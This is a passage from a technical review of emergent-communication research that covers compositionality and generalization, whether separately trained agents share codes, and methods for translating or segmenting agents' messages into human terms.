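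*On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (Cheng, Rita and Poibeau, 2023) found a similar advantage when new agents copied existing ones. Across 30 languages, imitators tended to need fewer passes through the data to reach 99 percent accuracy when the language had a higher topsim. Under supervised learning, the correlation was −0.65 for senders and −0.80 for receivers.

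They also had one new sender imitate between two and five experts with different languages. With reinforcement learning, the sender tended to favor the more compositional languages, most clearly when there were only two or three experts. With supervised training, it produced a blend of the experts' languages. Supervised training penalizes the sender for giving a low probability to any expert's message, so it does best by spreading probability across all of them. Reinforcement learning lets it settle on one expert, and the language that is easiest to learn has an early advantage.

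This suggests how compositional languages could spread even if the original speakers gain little from them. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review that compares these agents with people, the most reliable way to get compositional languages is to reset the networks periodically, so that new learners repeatedly have to learn the language. Adults, too, learn artificial languages better and faster when those languages are more compositional, and they generalize them in ways that match the choices of people they have never met.

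### Scarce data

Later experiments did find that topsim predicts generalization when agents see only a small fraction of the possible combinations of attributes. In *Emergent Communication*, agents trained on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values. The researchers tested each language by training a fresh receiver on it. With the usual method, this receiver got 58 percent of the attributes of new objects right, and topsim was 0.22.

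The original receiver overfitted to the training messages, which also affected the sender because it was learning to suit that receiver. When the researchers restarted the receiver after every update to the sender and stopped its training before it overfitted, accuracy rose to 95 percent and topsim to 0.39. When they varied how long each receiver trained, the two scores rose and fell together.

They suggest that Chaabouni and colleagues missed this link because ordinary training produces only a narrow range of topsim scores. That explanation doesn't fit the three-symbol setting, where scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, or the results of Cheng and colleagues, who trained all 30 of their pairs by the usual method in a world of the same size. Topsim in those pairs ranged only from 0.26 to 0.43, yet its correlation with accuracy on new combinations was about 0.8. The correlation was 0.74 for bosdis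 but only 0.29 for posdis, which was the best sign of generalization in the earlier study.

The amount of training data is a better explanation. With 4,000 objects, each attribute value appears in about 400 of them, a given pair of values in about 40, a given set of three in about 4, and a given set of four in fewer than one on average. If a symbol's meaning depends on one attribute, the receiver gets hundreds of examples of each use. If it depends on four attributes at once, the receiver sees most uses once or not at all, so an irregular language is harder to learn when data are scarce.

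| Study | Share of combinations in training | Receiver tested | Link with accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues | 90% | Original | Significant in 4 of 141 settings |
| Chaabouni and colleagues | 90% | New | About 0.8 in the three-symbol setting |
| Conklin | 60% | Original | Strong early in training, then fades |
| *Emergent Communication* | 0.4% | New | Strong for topsim |
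| Cheng and colleagues | 0.5% | Original | About 0.8 for topsim |

The link between compositionality and generalization is strong when the receiver has had little opportunity to learn exceptions, because it is new, has seen few combinations or is still early in training. The link is weak when the original receiver has trained to completion on most of the possible combinations. Many different codes then work almost perfectly, so there is little difference in accuracy for a measure of structure to predict.

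### Rare values and unusual tasks

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, kept the game with two attributes of 100 values each but changed the test. They included the value 0 in only three training inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and tested the agents on the other 196 pairs that contain a 0. They compared the original networks with a design that had done well on similar problems and that uses attention, a mechanism for focusing on particular parts of the input.

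| | Original networks | Attention-based networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary new pairs | 91% | 98% |
| Accuracy on new pairs with a 0 | 0% | 42% |
| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topsim | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No pair with a low posdis or topsim generalized to the rare value, although some pairs with high scores also failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for generalization, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues found it sufficient but not necessary.

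The evidence that compositional language is necessary for generalization is limited, because the original networks did poorly on this test whatever the language. A receiver of the original design that was taught a perfectly regular, hand-designed code got only 44 percent of the rare pairs right, so the code that emerged in the full game can't fully explain the receiver's failure there.

Agents usually got the other value in the pair right but replaced the 0 with the same wrong value, whatever it was paired with. A compositional language could still fail because agents could combine symbols but had not learned a separate one for 0 in that position. The test therefore measures both how well agents combine words and how well they learn a word from two or three examples.

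The best code also depends on the receiver's task. In 2020, Eugene Kharitonov and Marco Baroni wrote the sender's messages by hand and found tasks in which a non-compositional code generalized better. Auersperger and Pecina explain how this can happen when the receiver must turn each object into another according to an arbitrary list. If the message describes the original object, the receiver has to memorize the list, which doesn't help with new objects. If the sender's code already applies the list, the receiver only has to copy out the result. Auersperger and Pecina accept this but argue that the same factors recur across many tasks in ordinary life, so separate words for them are usually worth having.

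With photographs, the link with topsim disappears again. In *Emergent Communication*, stopping the receiver's training early raised accuracy on photographs of faces from 39 to 69 percent when agents trained on a hundredth of the data. On a general collection of photographs, it rose from 51 to 64 percent. These gains did not correlate with gains in topsim. The researchers infer that topsim doesn't capture the structure of languages about images. This is plausible because photographs have no definite list of attributes from which to calculate distances. But the same result would be expected if those languages generalized for reasons unrelated to compositional structure.

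### Building composition into training

Recent methods try to produce compositional codes deliberately. Elberg and colleagues pass a language through generations of senders. Each new sender learns messages that lead the old receiver to reconstruct the same image as before, but these need not match the old messages. Combined with two other changes, this raised topsim, a measure of compositional structure, from 0.244 to 0.292 on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, and reconstruction error fell slightly. On pictures of a robot arm, topsim rose from 0.133 to 0.153, but error also rose, from 0.015 to 0.020.

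*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* splits the observations among several senders. With two senders, 54 percent of runs produced a compositional code, and accuracy on held-out cases averaged 79.3 percent. With four, all 80 runs did, and accuracy averaged 98.3 percent. A control used one sender with 625 possible messages, the same number two senders can produce together with two five-valued symbols each. Only 7 of its 20 runs were compositional, yet its accuracy was 87.1 percent, higher than with two senders. The share of compositional runs therefore doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy.

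*CtD* ("composition through decomposition") teaches agents single concepts before having them combine concepts. In the first stage, the sender sees several targets that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and must communicate that property. It chooses from a codebook, a fixed-size set of vectors that it adjusts during training and uses as words. In the second stage, it describes objects with several of these words. The test phrases never appear in training.

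| Objects | Second stage only | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Colored shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

In the first three rows, agents that had learned only single concepts could combine them, as the original argument for compositionality predicted. The code for lists of attributes had a bosdis of 0.98 but a posdis of only 0.05, because its words, like the symbols in Language 3, have no fixed order.

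The researchers supplied much of this structure themselves by grouping the targets by concept, matching the message length to the number of concepts in a phrase, and giving the codebook as many words as there were concepts. The QR codes had no visible parts that corresponded to the concepts. On these images, agents without the first stage reached 98 percent accuracy on new combinations, with posdis and bosdis scores of almost zero. They only had to pick out the right image, which they could do from any pattern that distinguished it from the others, without finding the five attributes it encoded.

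## Whether separately trained agents share a code

Most games do not determine which symbol goes with which meaning, so two agents that train together settle on their own code, and a new receiver has to learn it. The pair's success shows that their code works, but not that other agents share it, or even that the two of them would interpret each symbol the same way.

Suppose a drone guides a ground vehicle to one of four sectors by sending one of four symbols. The pair succeeds if the vehicle reaches the right sector. The two interpret a symbol alike if the drone would respond to it as the vehicle does. An outsider can read the code after relabeling if some fixed exchange of symbols, such as swapping 1 and 3, turns it into the outsider's own. A code can succeed without having either of the other two properties. If one drone's symbols stand for sectors and another's stand for steering directions,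 both drones can guide their vehicles perfectly, but no relabeling turns one code into the other, because the direction to a sector depends on where the vehicle is.

### Success without shared interpretation

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put the sender and receiver of a Lewis game in separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green state and sends a signal. The receiver, who cannot see the state, opens or closes a switch. Both earn 1 if the switch position suits the color and −1 if it doesn't, but nobody tells them which position suits which color, and the sender never sees the switch. The two agents swap roles from game to game. Each keeps one record of how well its signals have worked for each color, and a separate record of how well its actions have worked for each signal.

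The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 games the average reward was 1.00, the maximum. They then checked whether the sender, given its own signal, would have made the receiver's choice. It would have done so in only 49 percent of games, and in most repetitions the figure was close to 0 or 100 percent.

Each pair develops two one-way codes, from A to B and from B to A. Nothing in the game connects the way A sends with the way A reads, so the two codes agree about half the time. When they disagree, A sends m0 for red but acts as if the state were green when it receives m0. Both agents still earn full reward. The mismatch matters if A uses its own reading of m0 to work out what B did, because A will then infer the wrong rule for the switch.

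A shared interpretation also matters when a third agent joins. The newcomer cannot read m0 as red from A and as green from B, and neither A nor B can change without failing with the other. After another 10,000 games, the average reward had recovered only to 0.80, whereas populations that already shared an interpretation did recover.

When three agents, A, B and C, all played one another from the start, they earned a reward of 0.99, the sender's own reading of a signal matched the receiver's choice 98 percent of the time, and a fourth agent joined without lasting harm. The shared code follows from the pairings. B and C must both understand A, and A and B must both understand C, so all three read signals alike. Each agent's signals must suit this common reading, so each also sends as it reads. This reasoning fails if two of the three never play each other, and in that case the match was only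 50 percent and the reward fell to about 0.7 once the two could meet. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that having three agents who all interact is necessary, but by the same reasoning a ring of five agents, each playing only its two neighbors, would also be enough.

### What a channel is worth to three robot teams

In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, researchers at Purdue University studied codes in a less abstract setting by training pairs of simulated robots on three tasks. In each task, only one robot knows which of four equally likely goals is correct.

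- A drone sees which sector holds the goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there. They cannot touch, so the vehicle can learn the sector only from messages or by searching.
- Two arms grip a bar and carry it to a target that one of them cannot see. That arm also gets no information about the bar or its partner's hand.
- Two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, which join their bodies rigidly.

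Each sender can use four symbols, or 2 bits per decision. With the hand-built code, a script sends the symbol for the correct goal and only the receiver learns. With the learned code, both agents start from random weights. The table gives the average success rate over 25 training runs.

| | Drone and vehicle | Two arms | Two humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |
| Learned code, 2 bits | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
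| Hand-built code, 2 bits | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Channel without the 2-bit limit | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The score of zero for a silent drone is misleading because the vehicle learned to stand still. A scripted vehicle that drove to one sector without messages succeeded 24 percent of the time, so the learned code raised the success rate by about 74 percentage points over that baseline.

No channel helped the humanoids. The researchers suggest this is because each robot can sense through the handles where its partner is going. This is plausible, but teams without a channel already succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, so no channel could have shown a benefit.

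The arms needed messages but usually failed to develop useful ones. Their runs tended to either succeed or fail, so the researchers also report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. It was 1.000 for the hand-built code, 0.482 for the learned code and 0.368 for silence. The learned code's advantage over silence was not statistically significant. The hand-built code used the same four symbols, so a lack of bandwidth cannot explain why the learned code did worse.

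To find the cause, the researchers started new runs from networks that had trained with the hand-built code. The receiver already knew how to follow messages, but the sender had to learn to produce them. Average success rose from 0.562 to 0.857, with improvement in 16 of the 25 runs and a decline in 2. The agents can therefore use and keep a good code over the learned channel, so the likely obstacle is discovering one. The size of the gain is less informative, because these agents also inherited movement skills and had twice as much total training.

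The claim that physical coupling determines the value of a channel is less certain, because the three tasks also differ in their robots and goals. Restoring the blinded arm's information about the bar would have isolated the effect, but the researchers did not run that version.

### What a message should carry

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* includes a proof that, when bandwidth is scarce, the best message depends only on how much better or worse each of the receiver's possible actions is in the present situation. The best message is therefore not necessarily the one that describes the most of what the sender sees.

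Suppose a sender can send one bit to a vehicle that can only go west or east, and the goal is in the northwest, southwest, northeast or southeast. A code for "north" or "south" and a code for "west" or "east" each carry exactly 1 bit about the goal, but the vehicle goes the right way only half the time with the first code and always with the second.

The proof works by removing detail from the message. If a sender uses different symbols for northwest and southwest, it could instead pick between those symbols at random, in the same overall proportions, whenever the goal is in the west. The receiver would act just as well, but the messages would carry less information. A code that spends scarce capacity on the distinction therefore cannot be optimal. Formally,

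I(H; M | Ψ) = 0,

where H is what the sender has observed, M is the message and Ψ is the part of H that bears on the receiver's choice. (The full statement also conditions on any randomness the agents share.) In a small game that the researchers solved exactly, a code designed to reconstruct the state wasted 47 percent of the value of communicating, though this percentage is specific to that game.

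Knowing the current symbol in the learned drone code made guesses of the goal sector 17.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common sector. The improvement was 16.7 points for the bearing the vehicle had to steer. The symbols carried a little information about distance (2.1 points) and elapsed time (1.1), and no significant information about whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way.

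The researchers describe the code as a mixture of sector name and steering command, and consider this consistent with their theorem. But elsewhere in the paper they predict that the code will track steering and not the sector. The sector also makes some bearings more likely, so a code for either sector or steering would score on both. Comparing moments with the same sector but different bearings would separate the two. The theorem may not apply here, because it concerns channels too narrow to carry everything useful, and four symbols are enough to name four sectors.

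### Cross-play and relabeling

Researchers use cross-play to test whether separate runs produce the same code. They pair the sender from one run with the receiver from another, much as Ni and colleagues mixed their Overcooked partners, and compare that pair's score with the self-play score, which comes from agents in the same run.

If a sender and receiver each use a random one-to-one code between K meanings and K symbols, the receiver gets on average one meaning in K right, which is no better than guessing. The same pattern appears in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, where messages raised the average score of agents trained together by 0.288. Across 90 pairings of agents from different runs, the average gain was 0.001, and messages lowered the score in 51 of them.

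The Purdue researchers tested all 600 ordered pairs of different runs on the drone task. Success fell from 0.980 in self-play to 0.144 in cross-play, below the 0.242 of the scripted vehicle without messages. Receiving messages from a separately trained agent was therefore worse than receiving none.

If the codes differed only in their labels, swapping symbols correctly would restore success. The researchers tried one relabeling for the whole game, then a separate one for each of four kinds of situation. They also ran a shuffled control meant to destroy any real correspondence between the codes.

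| Relabeling | Share of the lost success recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole game | 17.3% | 12.6–22.6% |
| One for each kind of situation | 14.7% | 10.2–19.6% |
| Shuffled control | 8.6% | 3.9–13.7% |

The best relabeling leaves at least 77 percent of the gap unclosed, even at the top of its interval. The control shows that a relabeling can help without matching meanings, for instance by moving messages onto symbols that the receiver has received more often. Roughly half of the 17.3 percent recovery may come from this effect. Without the control, the recovery would look like evidence of some shared structure.

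Another of the paper's theorems predicts a better result. Under certain conditions, including a tight limit on bandwidth and no ties between different ways of grouping situations, all optimal codes are relabelings of one another, provided the labels may change with circumstances that both agents know. Such a code is called identifiable. In one small game, the optimal code was identifiable with two or four symbols, but with three symbols two different groupings tied for best. The drone experiment was a poor test of the theorem because games ended as soon as the vehicle arrived. This left only about nine usable steps per pair in one of the four kinds of situation and about two in another, too few to fit a relabeling.

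A dictionary compiled from one pair of agents may not work for another. The researchers fitted a table that translates symbols into sectors. Within a run, the table was right 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent for always naming the most common sector. On other runs it was right 27.1 percent of the time, and 41.6 percent after relabeling, still below that baseline. The codes may still be translatable, since a translator that also used the vehicle's position might do better. But until someone tests an interpretation of one run's symbols on other runs, it is a finding about that run only.

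Agents from different runs of one program might resemble each other more than agents from separate developers would. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying details such as network type and learning schedule. Agents from different versions of the program scored 4.85 together, almost the same as agents from different runs of one version (4.89). The researchers tested only one game and one training method, and that method was designed for playing with unfamiliar partners.

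### Making codes readable by strangers

That method, called other-play, randomly relabels the equivalent parts of the game for each agent during training, so that agents can't rely on arbitrary conventions. But as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out, removing those conventions does not by itself determine what the agents should coordinate on, since nothing distinguishes the symbols if they are all interchangeable.

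*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* makes messages and goals distinguishable by giving messages different penalties and goals different frequencies. The most efficient code then uses the message with the lowest penalty for the most common goal, and separately trained agents can find this code independently. Some messages still had equal penalties, and agents trained in the ordinary way chose among these arbitrarily, scoring 0.95 with their training partners and 0.24 with separately trained agents. Agents that learned to treat messages with equal penalties as interchangeable scored 0.93 with both. Both differences were necessary, since the score with separately trained agents was only 0.27 when messages had no penalty and 0.20 when goals were equally common.

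Separately trained language models can fail to share a code even when they rely on the ordinary meanings of words. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal to its partner with a light or pay to reveal the animal. Gemini 3 Pro concluded that "on" usually means cat, while GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention. Two strangers should have paid, because paying guaranteed a profit. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 rarely paid and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information.

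Channel randomization instead trains agents to set up a code each time they meet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) uses a game with three possible observations and five symbols. First, a teacher and a student both see each observation while the teacher sends a symbol for it. Then only the teacher sees an observation and sends a symbol, and the student must identify the observation. With ordinary training, agents stored a fixed code in their weights. They played perfectly with copies of themselves but were right only 39 percent of the time with agents they hadn't trained with, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

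In channel permutation, the program scrambles the symbols at the start of each game and keeps the same scrambling until the end, so the student can't rely on a fixed code and has to learn from the demonstration. Success with strangers rose to 96 percent. In message mutation, the program replaces individual symbols at random during the game. Success was 98 percent when it replaced 30 percent of the symbols, but only 49 percent when it replaced them all, because the teachers then had no reason to learn distinct symbols. Mutation also needed extra training signals that rewarded following the demonstrated code, so the two methods are not directly comparable.

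Cope and Schoots also tested agents on random codes. Students trained with permutation followed these codes almost perfectly, but teachers trained the same way did not adapt at all. The agents therefore share a procedure for establishing a code, but not necessarily the code itself. Someone trying to decode their messages would need a new dictionary for each game, but could compile it by watching the demonstration. The method requires a period in which both agents see the same things. When recordings of a community's conversations are available, *Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) proposes that a newcomer instead develop its own code and learn to translate between that code and the community's.

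Messages that resemble what they describe depend less on convention. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained separate groups of agents to communicate by drawing lines, with receivers choosing among ten images. For handwritten digits, success between groups rose from 23 percent when each group was a single agent to 90 percent when each had 256, compared with a target of 95 percent within groups. Having many senders but one receiver, or the reverse, helped much less. Agents in larger groups drew sketches that looked more like the images, and agents who drew closer likenesses tended to be better understood by agents from other groups. The sketches still looked highly abstract to people.

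## Translating emergent messages into human terms

Like an agent from another training run, a person trying to read an emergent code doesn't know what its messages mean, but researchers can look up what the sender observed each time it sent one. They can use these records to pair messages with phrases in a human language, but first they have to decide whether a translation should preserve what the message reveals about the sender's situation or what it leads the receiver to do.

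Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, call the first kind of meaning semantic and the second pragmatic, and show that they can conflict. In one version of their example, a sender sees a large hexagon, a small octagon or a large triangle, and a receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small." The sender's language has a word for each shape. The receiver's language has only "many" for shapes with many sides and "few" for the triangle. There are two ways to translate "hexagon":

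| Translation | What the receiver believes | Divergence from the original belief | Correct lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | Hexagon or octagon, equally likely | 1 bit | Half the time |
| "few" | Triangle | Infinite | Always |

"Few" leads to the right action through a false belief. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand what the agents communicate, not just cooperate with them.

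### Matching beliefs

Their agents' messages are vectors of 64 real numbers, which they call neuralese. Let x_a be what the sender observes and x_b what the receiver observes. The belief that message z induces is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b),

which follows from Bayes' rule once researchers know how likely the sender is to send z in each situation. The mismatch between a message z and a human phrase z′ is

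q(z, z′) = E[ D( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average covers situations in which the two are likely to be used. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

A simpler method would pick whatever people most often say in the situations where the agent sends z. Suppose a car is equally likely to be at a junction or far from it, and the agent sends z only at the junction. People at the junction say "ok" 60 percent of the time and "crossing" 40 percent, and elsewhere they always say "ok." The simpler method translates z as "ok." But someone who hears "ok" should infer a 37.5 percent chance (0.6/1.6) that the car is at the junction, a belief 1.4 bits away from the certainty that z gives. "Crossing" gives the same certainty as z, so belief matching chooses it even though people say it less often.

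Preserving beliefs also protects behavior to some extent. Andreas and colleagues prove that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and q is at most D, measured with natural logarithms, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. The bound is loose, since guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires a D of no more than 0.00125. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound allows the listener to lose the entire reward, so it gives no protection when "hexagon" is translated as "many", which has a D of 0.69.

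The researchers tested the method on naming colors, describing birds, and a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other must avoid colliding. For the driving game they recorded 382 games between people, who could send one to three words at a time. They then gave translated messages to a model of a human listener, which had to guess which of two situations the sender had been in. The model agreed with real people 77 to 83 percent of the time. *Translating Neuralese* reports these scores for agents' messages translated into English:

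| Task | Random phrase | Most likely phrase | Belief matching | Human messages, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Birds | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |

Belief matching works well for colors and birds, but in the driving game it is only a little better than guessing. A second driving test replayed a person's moves and translated that person's messages for the agent. The completion rate was 67 percent with belief matching and 64 percent with random translations. Two agents communicating in their own code reached only 71 percent, so the test could barely distinguish a good translation from a bad one.

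The translator can also choose only from phrases that people used. If the agents communicate a distinction that no player mentioned, it returns the nearest available phrase, and the reader can detect the mismatch only from a high q. *Translating Neuralese* argues that this limitation matters less when at least some people play as the agents do. A follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), found that when people and networks were in the same situation, the interpretations of their messages agreed on whether to pick out a given object nearly 90 percent of the time. That figure should be compared with a chance baseline. If each message picked out one object in ten at random, two unrelated messages would agree on 82 percent of objects.

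A more basic limit is that β describes what an ideal listener would infer if it knew how the sender chooses messages. The trained receiver may infer less or, as in the Guess Number game, ignore the message altogether. Belief matching would not reveal either problem.

### Translation without paired sentences

When agents talk about photographs that already have captions, researchers can pair each message with a caption of the same image and train an ordinary translation system. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) did this to compare emergent languages in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*. They also trained language models on emergent messages before training them on a small amount of human text. Emergent languages that translated better into captions tended to make this first stage of training more helpful for Hebrew (a correlation of 0.83). Topographic similarity, the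 most common measure of compositional structure, did not predict the benefit (0.003). The translation score here measures how useful an emergent language is for learning human language, not whether individual messages are translated correctly.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, removed the pairs. Their agents played referential games with about 117,000 photographs, using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The translator received two separate collections of text, the agents' messages and human captions from the same photograph dataset, with no indication of which message went with which caption. Training had three steps:

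1. A language model learns English from a large body of text.
2. The model continues training on both captions and messages, so that words and symbols come to share one space of vectors.
3. The model learns to restore sentences after the program has shuffled, dropped or blanked some of their words. It also translates captions into the code and back, and messages into English and back, and adjusts its weights to recover the originals.

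Back-translation, the round trip in the third step, makes the two directions consistent with each other but doesn't ensure that they are correct. A translator that swapped "cat" and "dog" in both directions would still recover every caption perfectly. Only statistical patterns, such as how common each animal is and what tends to appear beside it, can rule out such a swap. Taking the captions from the same dataset helps because the two collections then have nearly the same mix of subjects. Someone who didn't know what the agents were discussing wouldn't have this advantage.

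The games differed in how the nine distractors were chosen. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human caption. Each image had five captions, and the researchers used the best match. The CLIP score uses a separate network to measure how well the translation fits the image.

| Game | Distractors | Target found | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
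| Random | Any images | 80% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | Images from nine other categories | 78% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | Same broad group, such as animals | 77% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category | Same category, such as giraffes | 71% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | | 14% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce more detailed codes that were easier to translate. The supercategory game produced the most varied messages, but they translated worst. Agents in the category game used the smallest share of their vocabulary, perhaps because they relied on low-level features such as camera angle and background.

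### Fluent text and faithful text

A translator trained on captions can write a plausible caption without using the message. Levy and colleagues' baseline, which uses messages from untrained agents, does not test for this. None of the word sequences in the baseline translations appeared in the training text, so the translator was evidently not producing normal captions. A stock sentence about a man with a tennis racket would have had a BLEU score above 0.07 on many sports photographs. The comparison therefore shows that trained agents' messages allow the translator to write caption-like English, but not how much of the BLEU score comes from the content of the messages. The missing control is to score translations of the trained agents' messages against captions of other images. Fluency and style would stay the same, so any drop in the score would have to come from content.

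The CLIP scores are better evidence because they depend on the image. Human captions scored 0.29, so the inter-category translations covered about 29 percent of the distance from the baseline to human captions, and the other games covered between 18 and 23 percent. BLEU and two similar overlap scores correlated strongly with one another (0.72) but only weakly with CLIP (0.26). Levy and colleagues point out that people can describe an image in many ways, so an accurate translation may share few words with the caption. A translation can also share nearly all its words with a caption and still be wrong. One example, which they chose from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU, describes a woman on a tennis court as a man. Another translation added "and a mouse" to a scene without one, which they attribute to the model filling out captions to the usual length.

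The codes may not contain enough detail for full sentences. In a separate test with images that each showed a single kind of object, the agents used 67 percent of the messages mostly for one of 12 broad groups, such as animals, but used only 23 percent for one group more than 90 percent of the time. A translator trained on pairs of messages and captions would have shown how much of a caption can be recovered from six symbols.

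Levy and colleagues also trained the same system on Chinese captions, whose correct translations are known. It scored 5.65 BLEU, below all four emergent codes, though it had only about 30,000 Chinese captions to train on. In one example, it turned a caption about two zebras strolling on a grassland into a fluent sentence about a herd of elephants crossing a green field. Back-translation cannot detect this kind of mistake, and a system that makes it can still get a BLEU score similar to those of the emergent codes.

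*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) gives a reason for optimism about translating without paired examples. Across millions of translations, a systematic error should eventually produce sentences that make no sense, such as one about elephants with black and white stripes. But the language must be rich enough to reveal errors this way, and a six-symbol message describing one photograph gives few chances to spot them.

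*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a shuffle test for translated conversations. The translator handles each turn separately, and a language model judges whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled one. Invented translations should score about 50 percent, because a translator that makes up each turn separately can't make the turns fit together. On human languages with little written material and on ten constructed languages, the test correlated highly with standard scores based on reference translations. A perfect translation can still fail if the turns don't depend on one another, and Paradise and colleagues doubt that the test applies to image captions. The test would also often miss a translator that swapped "zebra" and "elephant" throughout a conversation, because the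 original order would make just as much sense.

For codes about images, the trained receiver offers a better test. Researchers could translate a human caption into the code and see whether the receiver picks the right photograph. A translator that confused zebras with elephants would fail this test. Levy and colleagues suggest that future work translate the agents' own messages into English and back, but that would not reveal the confusion, because the second translation would reverse the error.

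### Extracting rules

Other methods look for regularities in messages instead of translating them into sentences. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that starts from a list of attributes for each image. It groups messages by the value of one attribute, finds positions where every message in the group has the same symbol, records combinations of positions that vary together, and discards positions that never change in any group.

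They applied it to pictures of two shapes in one of four spatial arrangements. In one training setup, all messages followed the pattern 13-12-XX-10-10-10-10-10-YY-ZZ, so only three of the ten symbols varied. When the shapes were empty squares or crosses, XX was 12 and YY was 10. When one shape was a filled square and the other a filled circle, XX, YY and ZZ were all 10, which conveyed that both were filled but not which was which. No symbol depended on the arrangement. This helps explain why receivers found the target in only 23.5 percent of games, and does so more specifically than a low topographic similarity score would.

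The requirement that every message in a group agree is strict. The researchers first removed any message that made up less than 15 percent of those for a given combination of shapes and arrangement, so the rules leave out the sender's rarer messages. They did not test ASRD on a code with known rules, but the small languages used earlier to illustrate compositionality show where it would work poorly. In Language 3, where a always means "red" but can come first or last, the two messages for red objects are ac and da. They have no symbol in the same position, so the algorithm could at best record both messages whole. Something similar happened with photographs of people, animals and round objects. Receivers were right about 95 percent of the time, but for one sender each rule tied a long combination of symbols to a single value, such as skateboarding.

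### Dividing messages into units

*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* introduces CSAR (count, select, ablate, repeat), an algorithm that looks anywhere in a message for morphemes, the smallest pieces that carry meaning. It calculates the mutual information between the presence of each string of symbols in a message and the presence of each set of attributes in the meaning. It then selects the pair with the highest mutual information, removes that pair from the messages and meanings where both occur, and starts again.

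In Language 3, a and "red" share 1 bit of mutual information, while the whole message ac and "red circle" share only 0.81. CSAR therefore selects the single symbols first and recovers the full dictionary. It would fail on Language 2, where c means "circle" after a and "square" after b. Once it removes a and b, c occurs equally often with circles and squares, and the context that separates them is gone. The paper acknowledges that this greedy procedure can commit to a wrong choice early.

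CSAR's main advantage over the other methods is that its developers tested it on artificial languages for which they knew every morpheme. These languages had different combinations of complications, including synonyms, ambiguous forms, meaningless symbols, variable order and units several symbols long. CSAR's F1 score for exact matches was 0.788, compared with 0.375 and 0.379 for two classic word-alignment methods from machine translation. F1 combines the share of the algorithm's units that are correct with the share of the true units that it finds. Most of CSAR's errors were units with one symbol or attribute too many or too few. Small samples, overlapping units and forms that carried several meanings at once reduced its accuracy most, while variable order made little difference.

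CSAR also made errors on human language. Given image captions and lists of the objects in each image, it correctly matched "cat" with cats, but it matched "kitchen" with ovens and "snow" with skis. The lists had no entries for kitchens or snow, so it matched those words with the objects that most often appeared with them. The same error could occur with an emergent code if the researchers' list of attributes is incomplete.

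The results are harder to trust on trained agents' codes. One game had four attributes with four values each, so 16 words would be enough to describe its 256 possible objects. CSAR found 223 units, with an average length of about three symbols when weighted by use. The agents may have had that many expressions, or the algorithm may have been fitting data left over from its early choices. In another game, CSAR matched the sequence 3-6 with "not gray," which looks convincing, but it also matched symbol 32 with circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles in separate entries.

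*GlossoGen* (2026) uses a language model to translate emergent messages, with a prompt meant to keep it from inventing structure. The model may split a message into parts only if swapping one part for another in the same frame changes the meaning in a corresponding way. If there isn't enough evidence, it should treat every message as an indivisible label.

| Method | Test with a known language | Evidence on trained agents' codes |
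|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | None | A model listener identifies the sender's real situation |
| Unsupervised translation | Chinese captions, with serious errors | Resemblance to captions and images |
| ASRD | None | Researchers judge whether the rules make sense |
| CSAR | Generated languages, exact F1 of 0.788 | Researchers judge whether the units make sense |

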